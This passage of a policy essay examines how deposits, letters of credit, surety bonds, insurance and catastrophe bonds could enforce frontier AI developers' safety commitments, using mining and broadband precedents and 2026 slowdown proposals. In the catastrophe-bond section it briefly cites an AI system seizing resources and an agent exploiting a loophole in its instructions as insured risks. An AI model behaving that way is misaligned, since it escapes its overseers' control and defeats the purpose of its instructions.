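It is therefore better to obtain the security while the company can easily afford it. If a regulator at first accepts a developer's own promise to pay, called a self-bond, it could require a letter of credit as soon as the developer's cash falls below its committed payments for the next year. For Anthropic that threshold would be $69.8 billion, which would leave it plenty of cash to provide one. But even with a solvent developer, a self-bond would be slower to collect, because the regulator would have to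 sue.

### When the sum is too small for the work

Coal companies forfeited security in more than 450 cases between July 2007 and June 2016, mostly in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have many small mines. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52 per cent of cases and fell short in about 22 per cent. In the other 26 per cent, officials didn't yet know whether it would be enough. These percentages leave out states' pooled funds, which never required each company to cover its full costs.

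A forfeiture can take years. In Utah, an operator stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. When the state reviewed the site in 2014, it asked for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 it already held. The operator never paid, and in 2017 the state collected the $445,000, which it then expected to be enough.

Some shortfalls arose because states miscalculated how much security was needed. A federal review in 2010 found that 10 of the 23 states it examined had at least one permit for which the security may have been inadequate. Kentucky's method left out the cost of moving equipment to the site. Pennsylvania hadn't based its figures on the actual size of the excavations.

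Other problems came from the design of the law. A regulator cannot approve a mine that it expects to cause long-term water pollution, so its estimate of cleanup costs never includes it. If the pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the company may have little left. Some states now use trust funds to pay for water treatment, because an ordinary bond suits work with an end date, which treatment may not have.

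If an evaluator certifies that an AI model's safeguards work, the parties may similarly set the security for the model's remaining time on sale as if no serious flaw could emerge. The agreement could require the developer to provide a fixed additional sum if the evaluator later withdraws the certificate, but the parties should agree to this term at the start, before the developer has a reason to resist it.

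The security may also be worthless if the guarantor fails. Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 from one failed surety company by May 2017, and Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another.

### Letters of credit for rural broadband

The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund is closer to the invented case because it relies on standby letters of credit. Through the fund, the FCC subsidises companies that build internet networks in rural areas. The companies receive money before they finish building, and the FCC wants to be able to recover it if they fail. The FCC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, Connect America Fund* (2020) set out the programme's framework. Winning bidders had ten business days after a public notice to obtain a letter for each state where they would build.

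The beneficiary is the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which runs the fund for the FCC. According to USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, the letter must cover at least one year of subsidy at first, 18 months in the second year, two years in the third and three years in the fourth. The increases stop once USAC has verified that the company is building on schedule. A company that receives $10 million a year would start with a $10 million letter and might need $30 million by the fourth year. In its guidance, the FCC tells banks to promise payment within one business day of receiving the right documents, compared with the legal maximum of seven.

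The FCC is much slower to reach that point. Its rules for a sister fund in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, in a section on the fund's letters of credit, lay out the sequence:

1. A company that misses a construction milestone has to report more often, and the fund withholds some of its subsidy.
2. If it hasn't fully caught up within 12 months, USAC demands repayment.
3. If it doesn't repay within six months, USAC may draw the entire letter, and the company may lose other federal subsidies.

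A letter from the head of an FCC bureau is evidence of the default, so the bank doesn't have to check how many houses were connected. The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund has its own version of these steps in the FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 54.806*, which includes a grace period after the sixth- and eighth-year milestones.

Eighteen months is a reasonable time to wait for a network, since a house connected a year late will still use the connection for decades. But it could be longer than a frontier model's time on the market. The FCC can also wait because it withholds future payments in the meantime, while the trustee in the invented case pays the developer nothing and so has nothing to withhold.

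There is no known public count of how often USAC has drawn on these letters. The programme is therefore a useful model for drafting and staging a security, but it offers little evidence of whether the letters made companies build faster. Even with a count, that would be hard to tell, because the same companies also risked losing their subsidies.

### How the requirements loosened

The cost of the letters of credit became a problem for the companies. To free capital for construction, the FCC (2024) widened the range of banks that could issue the letters, and let a company reduce its letter to one year's subsidy if it had connected 10 per cent of its required locations by the end of the second year. Some companies wanted to leave the programme because costs had risen, but the FCC didn't release them (Benton Institute, *A Troubled Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Program Comes Due*). Companies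 that miss their milestones still need letters for up to three years' subsidy.

A larger programme, Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD), had loosened its rules the year before. It distributes $42.5 billion through the states and originally required each company to provide a letter of credit for 25 per cent of its grant. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Will Allow Alternatives to Letter of Credit for BEAD Funding* (2023) reports that critics complained companies had to put up cash as collateral, which could keep small providers out. According to Fierce Network's *NTIA releases waiver for BEAD letter of credit rule*, the money would have been tied up for the whole project.

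A coalition that included public interest groups wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in charge, in September 2023. On 1 November the agency announced a waiver with four parts, which the NTIA (2023) notice lists:

- a credit union could issue the letter instead of a bank;
- a company could provide a performance bond for 100 per cent of the grant instead;
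- the security could shrink as the company completed milestones;
- the initial security could be only 10 per cent if the state paid the company in arrears.

For a $10 million grant, the last option reduced the letter from $2.5 million to $1 million. This was a concession to the industry, but the state also had much less public money at risk at any time, because the NTIA required it to reimburse the company for work over periods of no more than six months. It also makes some sense to reduce the security for a company that has already connected a tenth of its customers, since it has shown that it can build.

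In both programmes, though, the companies that complained that the security was expensive were the ones the government needed to do the work. An AI regulator that wants domestic developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals would hear the same complaint. It could agree to reduce the security only in return for closer monitoring, because a developer's high cost of capital doesn't make a breach any less profitable.

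### What carries over to frontier AI

The table compares these programmes with the invented case.

| | Texas wells | Coal mines | Rural broadband | Invented AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Plug wells and prevent pollution | Restore the land | Connect a set number of locations | Obtain a certificate before release |
| Basis for the sum | Depth or number of wells | Estimated cost of the work | One to three years' subsidy | Developer's gain from a breach |
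| Companies | About 5,300 in 2001 | Operators in 25 states | 417 applicants | Perhaps a dozen |
| Known draws | No count | More than 450 in nine years | No count | None |

An inspector can see whether a well has been plugged, and an official can count the houses that have been connected. The AI commitments closest to these older duties are those to produce a document by a certain date, because compliance is also relatively easy to check.

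The older programmes could also base the amount of security on the cost of repairs. Coal regulators still set the wrong amount in at least a fifth of the forfeitures, although they were estimating the cost of ordinary earthmoving. An uncertified release has no repair cost, so AI regulators would have to estimate the developer's gain instead, mostly from the developer's own figures. They should expect larger errors and leave a generous margin.

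The small number of developers makes it hard to learn from experience. The Texas bonds increased departures from about 10 to 16 per cent of producers, a clear change among thousands of companies. Among 12 developers, the same change would mean about two departures instead of one, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Researchers might learn more from frequent, minor duties such as quarterly reports. Twelve developers would have 96 deadlines in two years, so a fall in late reports from 24 to 10 would be some evidence of an effect, although one badly run company could account for much of it. But punctual reports wouldn't show that a developer would hold back a model worth billions.

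In all three industries, the government also controlled something the companies needed. Without the required security, a Texas producer couldn't renew its licence, a coal company couldn't get a permit, and an internet company couldn't collect its subsidy. An American AI developer generally needs no licence to release a model. If a legislature required security but gave nobody the power to block a release without it, a developer could ignore the requirement and wait to be sued.

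## Deposits to secure an agreement among several developers

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, arguing that less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI's leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but also that no lab could risk slowing down alone. An agreement among all developers would address this concern, but once the others had slowed down, each would be tempted to speed up again. Deposits could remove that temptation if every developer paid one before the agreement began and forfeited it by breaking the terms.

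### Why a developer breaks an agreement that it wants

Suppose developers A and B agree to slow down for six months, which costs each of them $10 billion in profit. Each slowdown also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $6 billion to each developer, whichever of them slowed down. If both keep the agreement, each gains $12 billion and gives up $10 billion, so each is $2 billion better off. If only A keeps it, A is $4 billion worse off and B is $6 billion better off.

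A therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever B does. It gains $6 billion instead of $2 billion if B slows down, and gains nothing instead of losing $4 billion if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both break the agreement and gain nothing, although both sincerely wanted it to hold. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows what A and B each gain or lose, in billions of dollars, if a developer that breaks the agreement always forfeits its deposit.

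| | No deposit (A, B) | $3 billion deposits (A, B) | $5 billion deposits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A slows down | −4, 6 | −4, 3 | −4, 1 |
| Only B slows down | 6, −4 | 3, −4 | 1, −4 |
| Neither slows down | 0, 0 | −3, −3 | −5, −5 |

With deposits of $3 billion, B still prefers to break the agreement, because it gets $3 billion by breaking it and only $2 billion by keeping it. Once the deposit exceeds $4 billion, each developer does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. If a breach has only a 50 per cent chance of leading to forfeiture, the deposit has to exceed $8 billion, for the same reason as with a single developer.

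These numbers may understate the loss to a developer that slows down alone. If B used the six months to capture the market, A might lose $10 billion instead of $4 billion. Deposits of $5 billion would then work only as long as each developer trusted the other to slow down. If A expected B to cheat, it would rather forfeit $5 billion than fall behind and lose $10 billion. To address this, the agreement could release A from its promise and return its deposit as soon as the trustee found B in default.

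### Paying in before the agreement starts

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) develops this mechanism for problems such as climate change, where no authority can punish a country that breaks its word. In the first stage, every player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone doesn't pay, the institution refunds the others and nobody is bound. If everyone pays, the institution returns a player's deposit only if that player makes its full contribution in the second stage.

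Let c be the contribution that the agreement requires of a player, a the cost to that player of each unit it contributes, and b the benefit it gets from each unit that anyone contributes. C is the total that all the players are supposed to contribute. The mechanism applies when

a > b > ac/C.

The first inequality means that a player loses by contributing alone, and the second that it gains if everyone contributes in full. The deposit, d, then has to satisfy

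d > (a − b)c.

In the example, each slowdown counts as one unit, a is $10 billion and b is $6 billion, so the minimum is again $4 billion.

The refund makes it safe to pay first, because A gets its money back if B stays out. If B pays, A's payment brings the agreement into force and earns A $2 billion. But if each developer expects the other to stay out, neither gains by paying, and the agreement never starts.

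A fee makes that failure more likely. Gerber and Wichardt consider an institution that keeps a small share of every deposit, even if the agreement doesn't start. A developer that expects the others to stay out then strictly prefers to stay out too. The deposit must also be slightly larger, because a developer that breaks its promise loses only the part it would have got back. With a 1 per cent fee, the minimum in the example rises to about $4.04 billion. The institution could instead charge the fee only if the agreement starts. A short deadline would limit how long early payers' cash sat idle.

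Each player also needs enough money for both the deposit and the contribution, which in the example comes to more than $14 billion. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting an ambitious goal into steps and returning the deposits after each one. The developers could agree to slow down for one month at a time, with deposits of just over $670 million. But a developer that was about to overtake the others could then decline to renew without defaulting. Requiring several months' notice would help, but the developers would then have to put up more money at once.

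### A model of safety commitments in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises between competing AI developers. Two developers race for about 100 rounds towards a prize much larger than their earnings along the way. Each developer either takes safety precautions throughout, which costs money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

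The outcome without promises depends on the risk of disaster. If unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do better without precautions when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or about 33 per cent when s is 1.5. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent for the same s, they tend to take precautions without any agreement. Between those levels, the group would do better with precautions, but competition leads developers to skip them.

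The developers in the model can then promise each other to be safe. A promise binds two developers only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. The model's 100 developers tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most. In the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy is to make the promise, keep it and punish those who break it, but to race without precautions against anyone who refuses to promise. This resembles the rule that nobody is bound until everyone has paid a deposit.

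Punishment by the other developer works well if it slows the cheat much more than the punisher. If it slows both equally, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results, but weaker ones in the middle range if the penalty is halved. Han and colleagues also compare this with punishing everyone who takes risks, whether or not they have made a promise. Punishing everyone discourages risk-taking even in low-risk races, where it is beneficial in the model.

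The last result depends on the model's assumption that the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is hurt. Under that assumption, precautions can be not worth taking even in a race with a 30 per cent risk of disaster. The result is therefore a poor guide to accidents that could kill bystanders.

The penalties also differ from a deposit. The heavier one cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, so the cheat loses the race, but a rich developer that forfeits a $5 billion deposit can keep training as fast as before. Han and colleagues left promises among more than two developers for later work, and their results come from equations with chosen values, not from observing companies. They cite laboratory experiments in which commitments helped people cooperate, including one on environmental agreements.

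### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a coordinated slowdown of "automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. The full text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't mention deposits or any other penalty.

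Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace of improvement. His plan has three steps, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. First, each developer would give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to development. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves for the third step, compared it with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible. Neither account of his plan includes a deposit.

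Deposits would fit best in the second step. Holland & Knight lists three things such an agreement could limit: the computing power used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on computing power would probably be the easiest to secure with a deposit, because an evaluator can compare the number in the agreement with data-centre records. A limit on using AI to improve AI would be much harder to secure, since it could cover anything from an automated research laboratory to an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix some code.

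For example, four developers might each deposit $5 billion and agree not to exceed a set amount of training computation for six months. The evaluators would report on each developer every month, and the trustee would start the default procedure if a report was missing or showed that the developer had exceeded the limit.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, the most immediate obstacle is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but if competitors agree simply to restrict output, the agreement is illegal whatever their reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to pace AI development as this kind of restriction, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

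Deposits could increase the antitrust risk. Cartels often collapse because their members secretly sell more than they agreed to, and a deposit that members forfeit for doing so is a good way to hold a cartel together. A deposit also leaves a clear record of the agreement. Having each developer make a separate promise to the trustee probably wouldn't avoid the problem, because each promise would take effect only if the others made theirs, and a court could treat that condition as evidence of an agreement.

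Amodei said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already said on 15 September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion, so this is not a formal FTC position. But a developer would be unwise to disregard his view when deciding whether to deposit $5 billion.

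The Justice Department sounded more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the department could issue guidance or review a specific plan in advance. In a 2014 statement, the two agencies reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but that statement doesn't necessarily cover an agreement on the pace of development. Guidance also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

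Developers cannot currently rely on the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, because the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines had included a safety zone for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers would together almost certainly exceed that share.

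Congress could pass an exemption that covers both the slowdown and the deposits. Without one, the developers could use deposits to secure promises that don't limit anyone's output. Each might forfeit money if it denied the evaluators access or failed to report an incident, while still deciding for itself how fast to develop its models. This would carry much less legal risk, but it would also do much less to slow the race.

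### Developers and countries that stay out

An agreement is most fragile when it requires every developer to join, but that requirement also removes the temptation to stay out. Suppose there are five developers, and each slowdown costs the developer that makes it $10 billion but is worth only $3 billion to each of the five. If all five slow down, each gains $5 billion. If only four do, each of the four gains $2 billion, while the fifth gains $12 billion without slowing down. Every developer would therefore be tempted to stay out of an agreement that could start with four members. If the agreement requires all five, a developer that refuses to pay the deposit gains nothing.

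But it also lets a single unwilling developer block the agreement. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was the only company conspicuously missing from those whose employees signed the July statement, although Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal in September. Smaller companies may object too. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

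Amodei's answer is to regulate all US frontier developers, since regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). He returned to legislation in a second essay in November and proposed five elements that he regarded as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a law set the pace for everyone, the developers wouldn't need a joint agreement, although the government might still want security from each of them. If no law passes, four willing developers could start without the fifth. They could agree that their promises end, and their deposits are refunded in full, if an evaluator finds that an outsider has nearly caught up.

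US law can't bind developers in China, and neither government seems eager for an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they would have to agree on who held the money. Gerber and Wichardt suggest an independent body such as the World Bank. They argue that its job would be fairly easy, because refusing to return a deposit is simpler than collecting a fine from a country that has broken the agreement. But the holder also has to decide whether a breach has occurred, and China might not trust a body in Washington to do that fairly. China would also be wary because Western governments froze Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. The US government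 might be just as unwilling to let a foreign trustee hold American companies' money.

The two countries could hold each other's deposits, but each would then gain by accusing the other of cheating. A neutral country could hold both deposits, and both sides could approve a panel of inspectors. At best, this would settle who holds the deposits. A government that thought AI would decide the military balance would still give up almost any sum to stay ahead.

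### Training in secret

A developer can hide a training run more easily than a public release. Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement that covered only releases would be easier to monitor, but it would leave out one of Amodei's main concerns, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

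The embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They might still miss a training run on computers that a subsidiary had rented abroad. The agreement could therefore require the developer to prove its compliance, which Gerber and Wichardt regard as an advantage of deposits. To get its money back, the developer would have to account for all its computing power, with statements from its cloud suppliers and records of its electricity use. An incomplete account would count as a default even if nobody had found a secret run.

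The evaluators also need to be independent of the developer they watch. The American Conservative, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Under a joint agreement, the developers could pay all the evaluators from a common fund, so that no developer could dismiss its own evaluator.

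## How it compares with insurance, surety bonds and catastrophe bonds

A bank that issues a letter of credit has little reason to monitor the developer's behavior, so every arrangement so far has needed a paid evaluator. An insurer has a reason to monitor its customer, because it loses money when the customer causes harm. Sureties and investors in catastrophe bonds may have one too.

In the invented case, the developer could instead use a surety bond, under which a surety company would promise to pay the trustee up to $250 million if the developer released its model without a certificate. The surety could investigate before paying, and would then claim the money back from the developer. With liability insurance, an insurer would pay people harmed by the model if the developer was legally responsible, and would normally bear that loss itself. A catastrophe bond pays out after a disaster from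 money that investors put up in advance, and the investors lose some or all of it.

The times in the last row of the table are rough.

| | Letter of credit or deposit | Surety bond | Liability insurance | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | A breach, as stated in a document | A breach, which the surety may dispute | Harm for which the developer is liable | A disaster defined in advance |
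| Who bears the loss | The developer, or the bank if the developer can't repay it | The developer, or the surety if the developer can't repay it | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | Investors |
| Who watches the developer | Evaluator and trustee | The surety, if it doubts it would be repaid | The insurer | Auditors and investors |
| How fast money arrives | Days after the demand | Weeks or months, longer in a dispute | Months or years | Weeks after a measurable event, years if a court must rule |

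### What a bank checks and what an insurer checks

The bank only needs to know whether the developer could repay the $250 million. An insurer normally can't recover a payout from the developer, so it has to consider how likely the developer is to cause harm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists what insurers can do about that risk. They can charge riskier customers more, leave each customer with part of any loss, require particular safeguards, monitor what the customer does, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results.

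A surety may behave like an insurer or a bank. Sureties for Texas oil-well bonds charged more to producers with poor safety records, many of which could not have repaid a claim. But a surety for Anthropic, which has more than $130 billion in cash, would expect to be repaid in full, so the surety would probably act much like a bank. Sureties are therefore more useful for supervising small developers than large ones.

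Insurance also weakens the customer's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. If a developer owes $1 billion in damages after an accident and its policy pays $900 million, the developer loses only $100 million, plus whatever the insurer adds to later premiums. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's supervision more than makes up for this. He thinks that could happen in frontier AI because developers' incentives are already poor: they are racing for customers, couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and share the benefits of any safety research they fund with their rivals.

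A letter of credit avoids most of this moral hazard. After a draw, a solvent developer has to repay the bank the full $250 million, so it has a reason to keep its commitments even if the bank never examines its models.

### Whether insurers know enough

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in a way that encourages developers to reduce risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees with part of their argument. Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, but AI has few such records and they soon go out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that claims can take a year or more to affect an insurer's models, while the length of task that an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks about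 eight times as long by the time a year-old claim affected the models.

Trout replies that insurers can test an AI system directly and cheaply, which they couldn't do with a reactor. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, but they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which was about the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. With 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout adds that even crude premiums help if they rise with the scale of a developer's activity, because they make reckless expansion more expensive.

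The nuclear record is encouraging, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models. Trout also has an interest in the question, since he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. He also concedes that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

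So far, insurers offer little of the cover that large developers need. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a fifth of the security in the invented case. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it doesn't exist "on planet Earth". Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

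Many insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. According to the broker Aon, more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers do cover is in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are unlikely to supervise this risk if they haven't noticed that they cover it.

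Even a small policy can be useful, because insurers often run simulations to measure how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit. Insurance might also help enforce the White House's Joint Commitment. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors' personal liability because of a safety problem the company had reported internally under the agreement. Directors would then have a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

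Trout doesn't think the market will solve the shortage on its own. If a law required many companies to carry around $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, he expects insurers would compete on price and do little to supervise the companies. He would prefer a requirement limited to catastrophes and a few major developers, ideally with a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Its members would share the losses, so they would have reason to police one another. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, which could not discipline its parent.

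### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers turn to investors for the cover that insurers won't provide. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors an annual coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

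The proposal considers three kinds of trigger:

- a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow;
- a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, which is fast but may not correspond to a real catastrophe;
- total losses from AI across the industry, which avoids disputes over who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

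A bond could also move the money into escrow after a measurable event and pay it out only once a court confirmed liability.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money each year. Because the risk is unfamiliar, they would want four to six times that amount on top, making the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

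At those rates, $250 million of cover from a catastrophe bond would cost a developer $25 million to $35 million a year, compared with about $3 million for a letter of credit at a fee of 1.25 per cent. The bond costs more because its investors take the loss, whereas a developer has to repay the bank that issued its letter of credit. The bond is therefore better for compensating victims but worse for punishing the developer.

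AI Frontiers would restore some of the incentive by linking the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. But the extra cost of a poor rating is small compared with the gain from releasing a model early. If a poor rating raised the coupon by four percentage points, a developer with $100 million of cover would pay $4 million more a year. In the earlier example, releasing a model two months early was worth $320 million.

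Trout and colleagues doubt that investors can replace insurers' supervision, because someone still has to assess the risk before anyone can sell a catastrophe bond. These bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. AI bonds have a further disadvantage for investors, because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against those shares.

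A variant called the AI risk bond would cover failures of today's systems, such as an agent that exploits a loophole in its instructions. Each developer would define its own trigger before selling the bond, on the grounds that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might misbehave. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return if the rating was poor.

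The weakness of this design is that investors lose money only when the trigger is met. They might accept a lower return on a bond whose trigger was so narrow that it would almost never pay out. To prevent this, the auditors would have to give such triggers a low rating, and investors would have to care about the rating even though the narrow trigger protected them.

### Disasters too large for private cover

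The US nuclear industry has a layered system for very large losses. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, plant operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI.

Trout's earlier proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), focused on the government's role. The government would promise to cover disasters that private insurers can't, and every developer would have to pay a fee for each training run above a computing threshold. The fee would depend on the amount of computing and on how dangerous experts expected the model to be.

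The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their models but would want a low fee. Trout would therefore use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer, and the government rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

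The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would give more matching money to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual matching formula, it would add $12 million if four developers each gave a project $1 million, but nothing if one developer gave $4 million alone.

Trout's fee would work mainly as a tax on training. A developer might respond by training a smaller model or making its models safer before the next survey. But the fee wouldn't penalize a developer for breaking a promise after paying, unless the breach raised its later fees. Trout also acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential disaster, so for those risks only the fee has any effect.

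*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other developers should pay the rest. If one developer caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $200 billion. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on audits, and Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to let them do so.

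Each competitor's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These factors reflect a company's size better than its caution, so a careful large developer might owe more than a reckless small one. The plan also assumes that the other developers could still pay, but a disaster that bankrupted one might frighten investors away from all of them.

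To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the developer responsible for the harm use up its own money before the others pay. He would consider exceptions, for example if its collapse might let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. The others' payments could then be loans to the developer. None of this would affect a developer that released an uncertified model without harming anyone.

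### An order to stop

A court or regulator that can stop a release doesn't need to work out how much the developer would gain from it. This is a major advantage when the gain might be $200 billion, an amount no bank would guarantee. An order can also take the model off the market, which drawing on a deposit or letter of credit can't do.

But an order is a severe response to a small breach. If a model brought in half of the $12 billion quarterly revenue in the earlier example, taking it off the market for three months would cost the developer $6 billion in sales, 24 times the $250 million security. A regulator would be reluctant to order that over a late report, and a court would probably object.

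Under the bills now in circulation, the government could stop a model only to prevent a near-term catastrophe. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei proposed broader powers on 30 November 2026, which would let regulators block commercial releases, and even training and internal use, if the risks were unacceptable. A regulator with those powers could stop the developer in the invented case without proving that its untested model was about to cause a disaster.

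On the same day, Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the decision. No deposit or order forced the company to wait, so a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay voluntarily. But Anthropic set its own standard and can decide when it has met it. For a deposit to secure such a delay, the company would have to promise not to start training until an evaluator had certified the new safeguards.

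### Which instrument suits which promise

A letter of credit or deposit works best when a missing document proves the breach, as with an overdue audit or a release without a certificate. A surety bond might be better when a small developer promises to complete a specific task, such as a full evaluation. The surety could investigate whether the developer had done the work properly, and the bond could allow the surety to pay someone else to finish it.

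Insurance pays whether or not a promise was broken, so it is better suited to outcomes that developers refuse to guarantee, such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack by someone who gets past a well-designed filter. Catastrophe bonds could add a few hundred million dollars for losses beyond what insurers will cover, but only the industry as a whole or the government could provide much more.

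Insurance and a letter of credit would work well together. The developer could promise to keep a particular policy in force and to deliver the insurer's inspection report to the trustee every quarter. The insurer would do the technical work that a bank can't, and the developer would risk losing its security if it refused to let the inspectors in. The trustee should be able to draw on the letter of credit if the report is missing, but not merely because it is critical. Otherwise the developer would have an incentive to mislead the inspectors to avoid losing $250 million.

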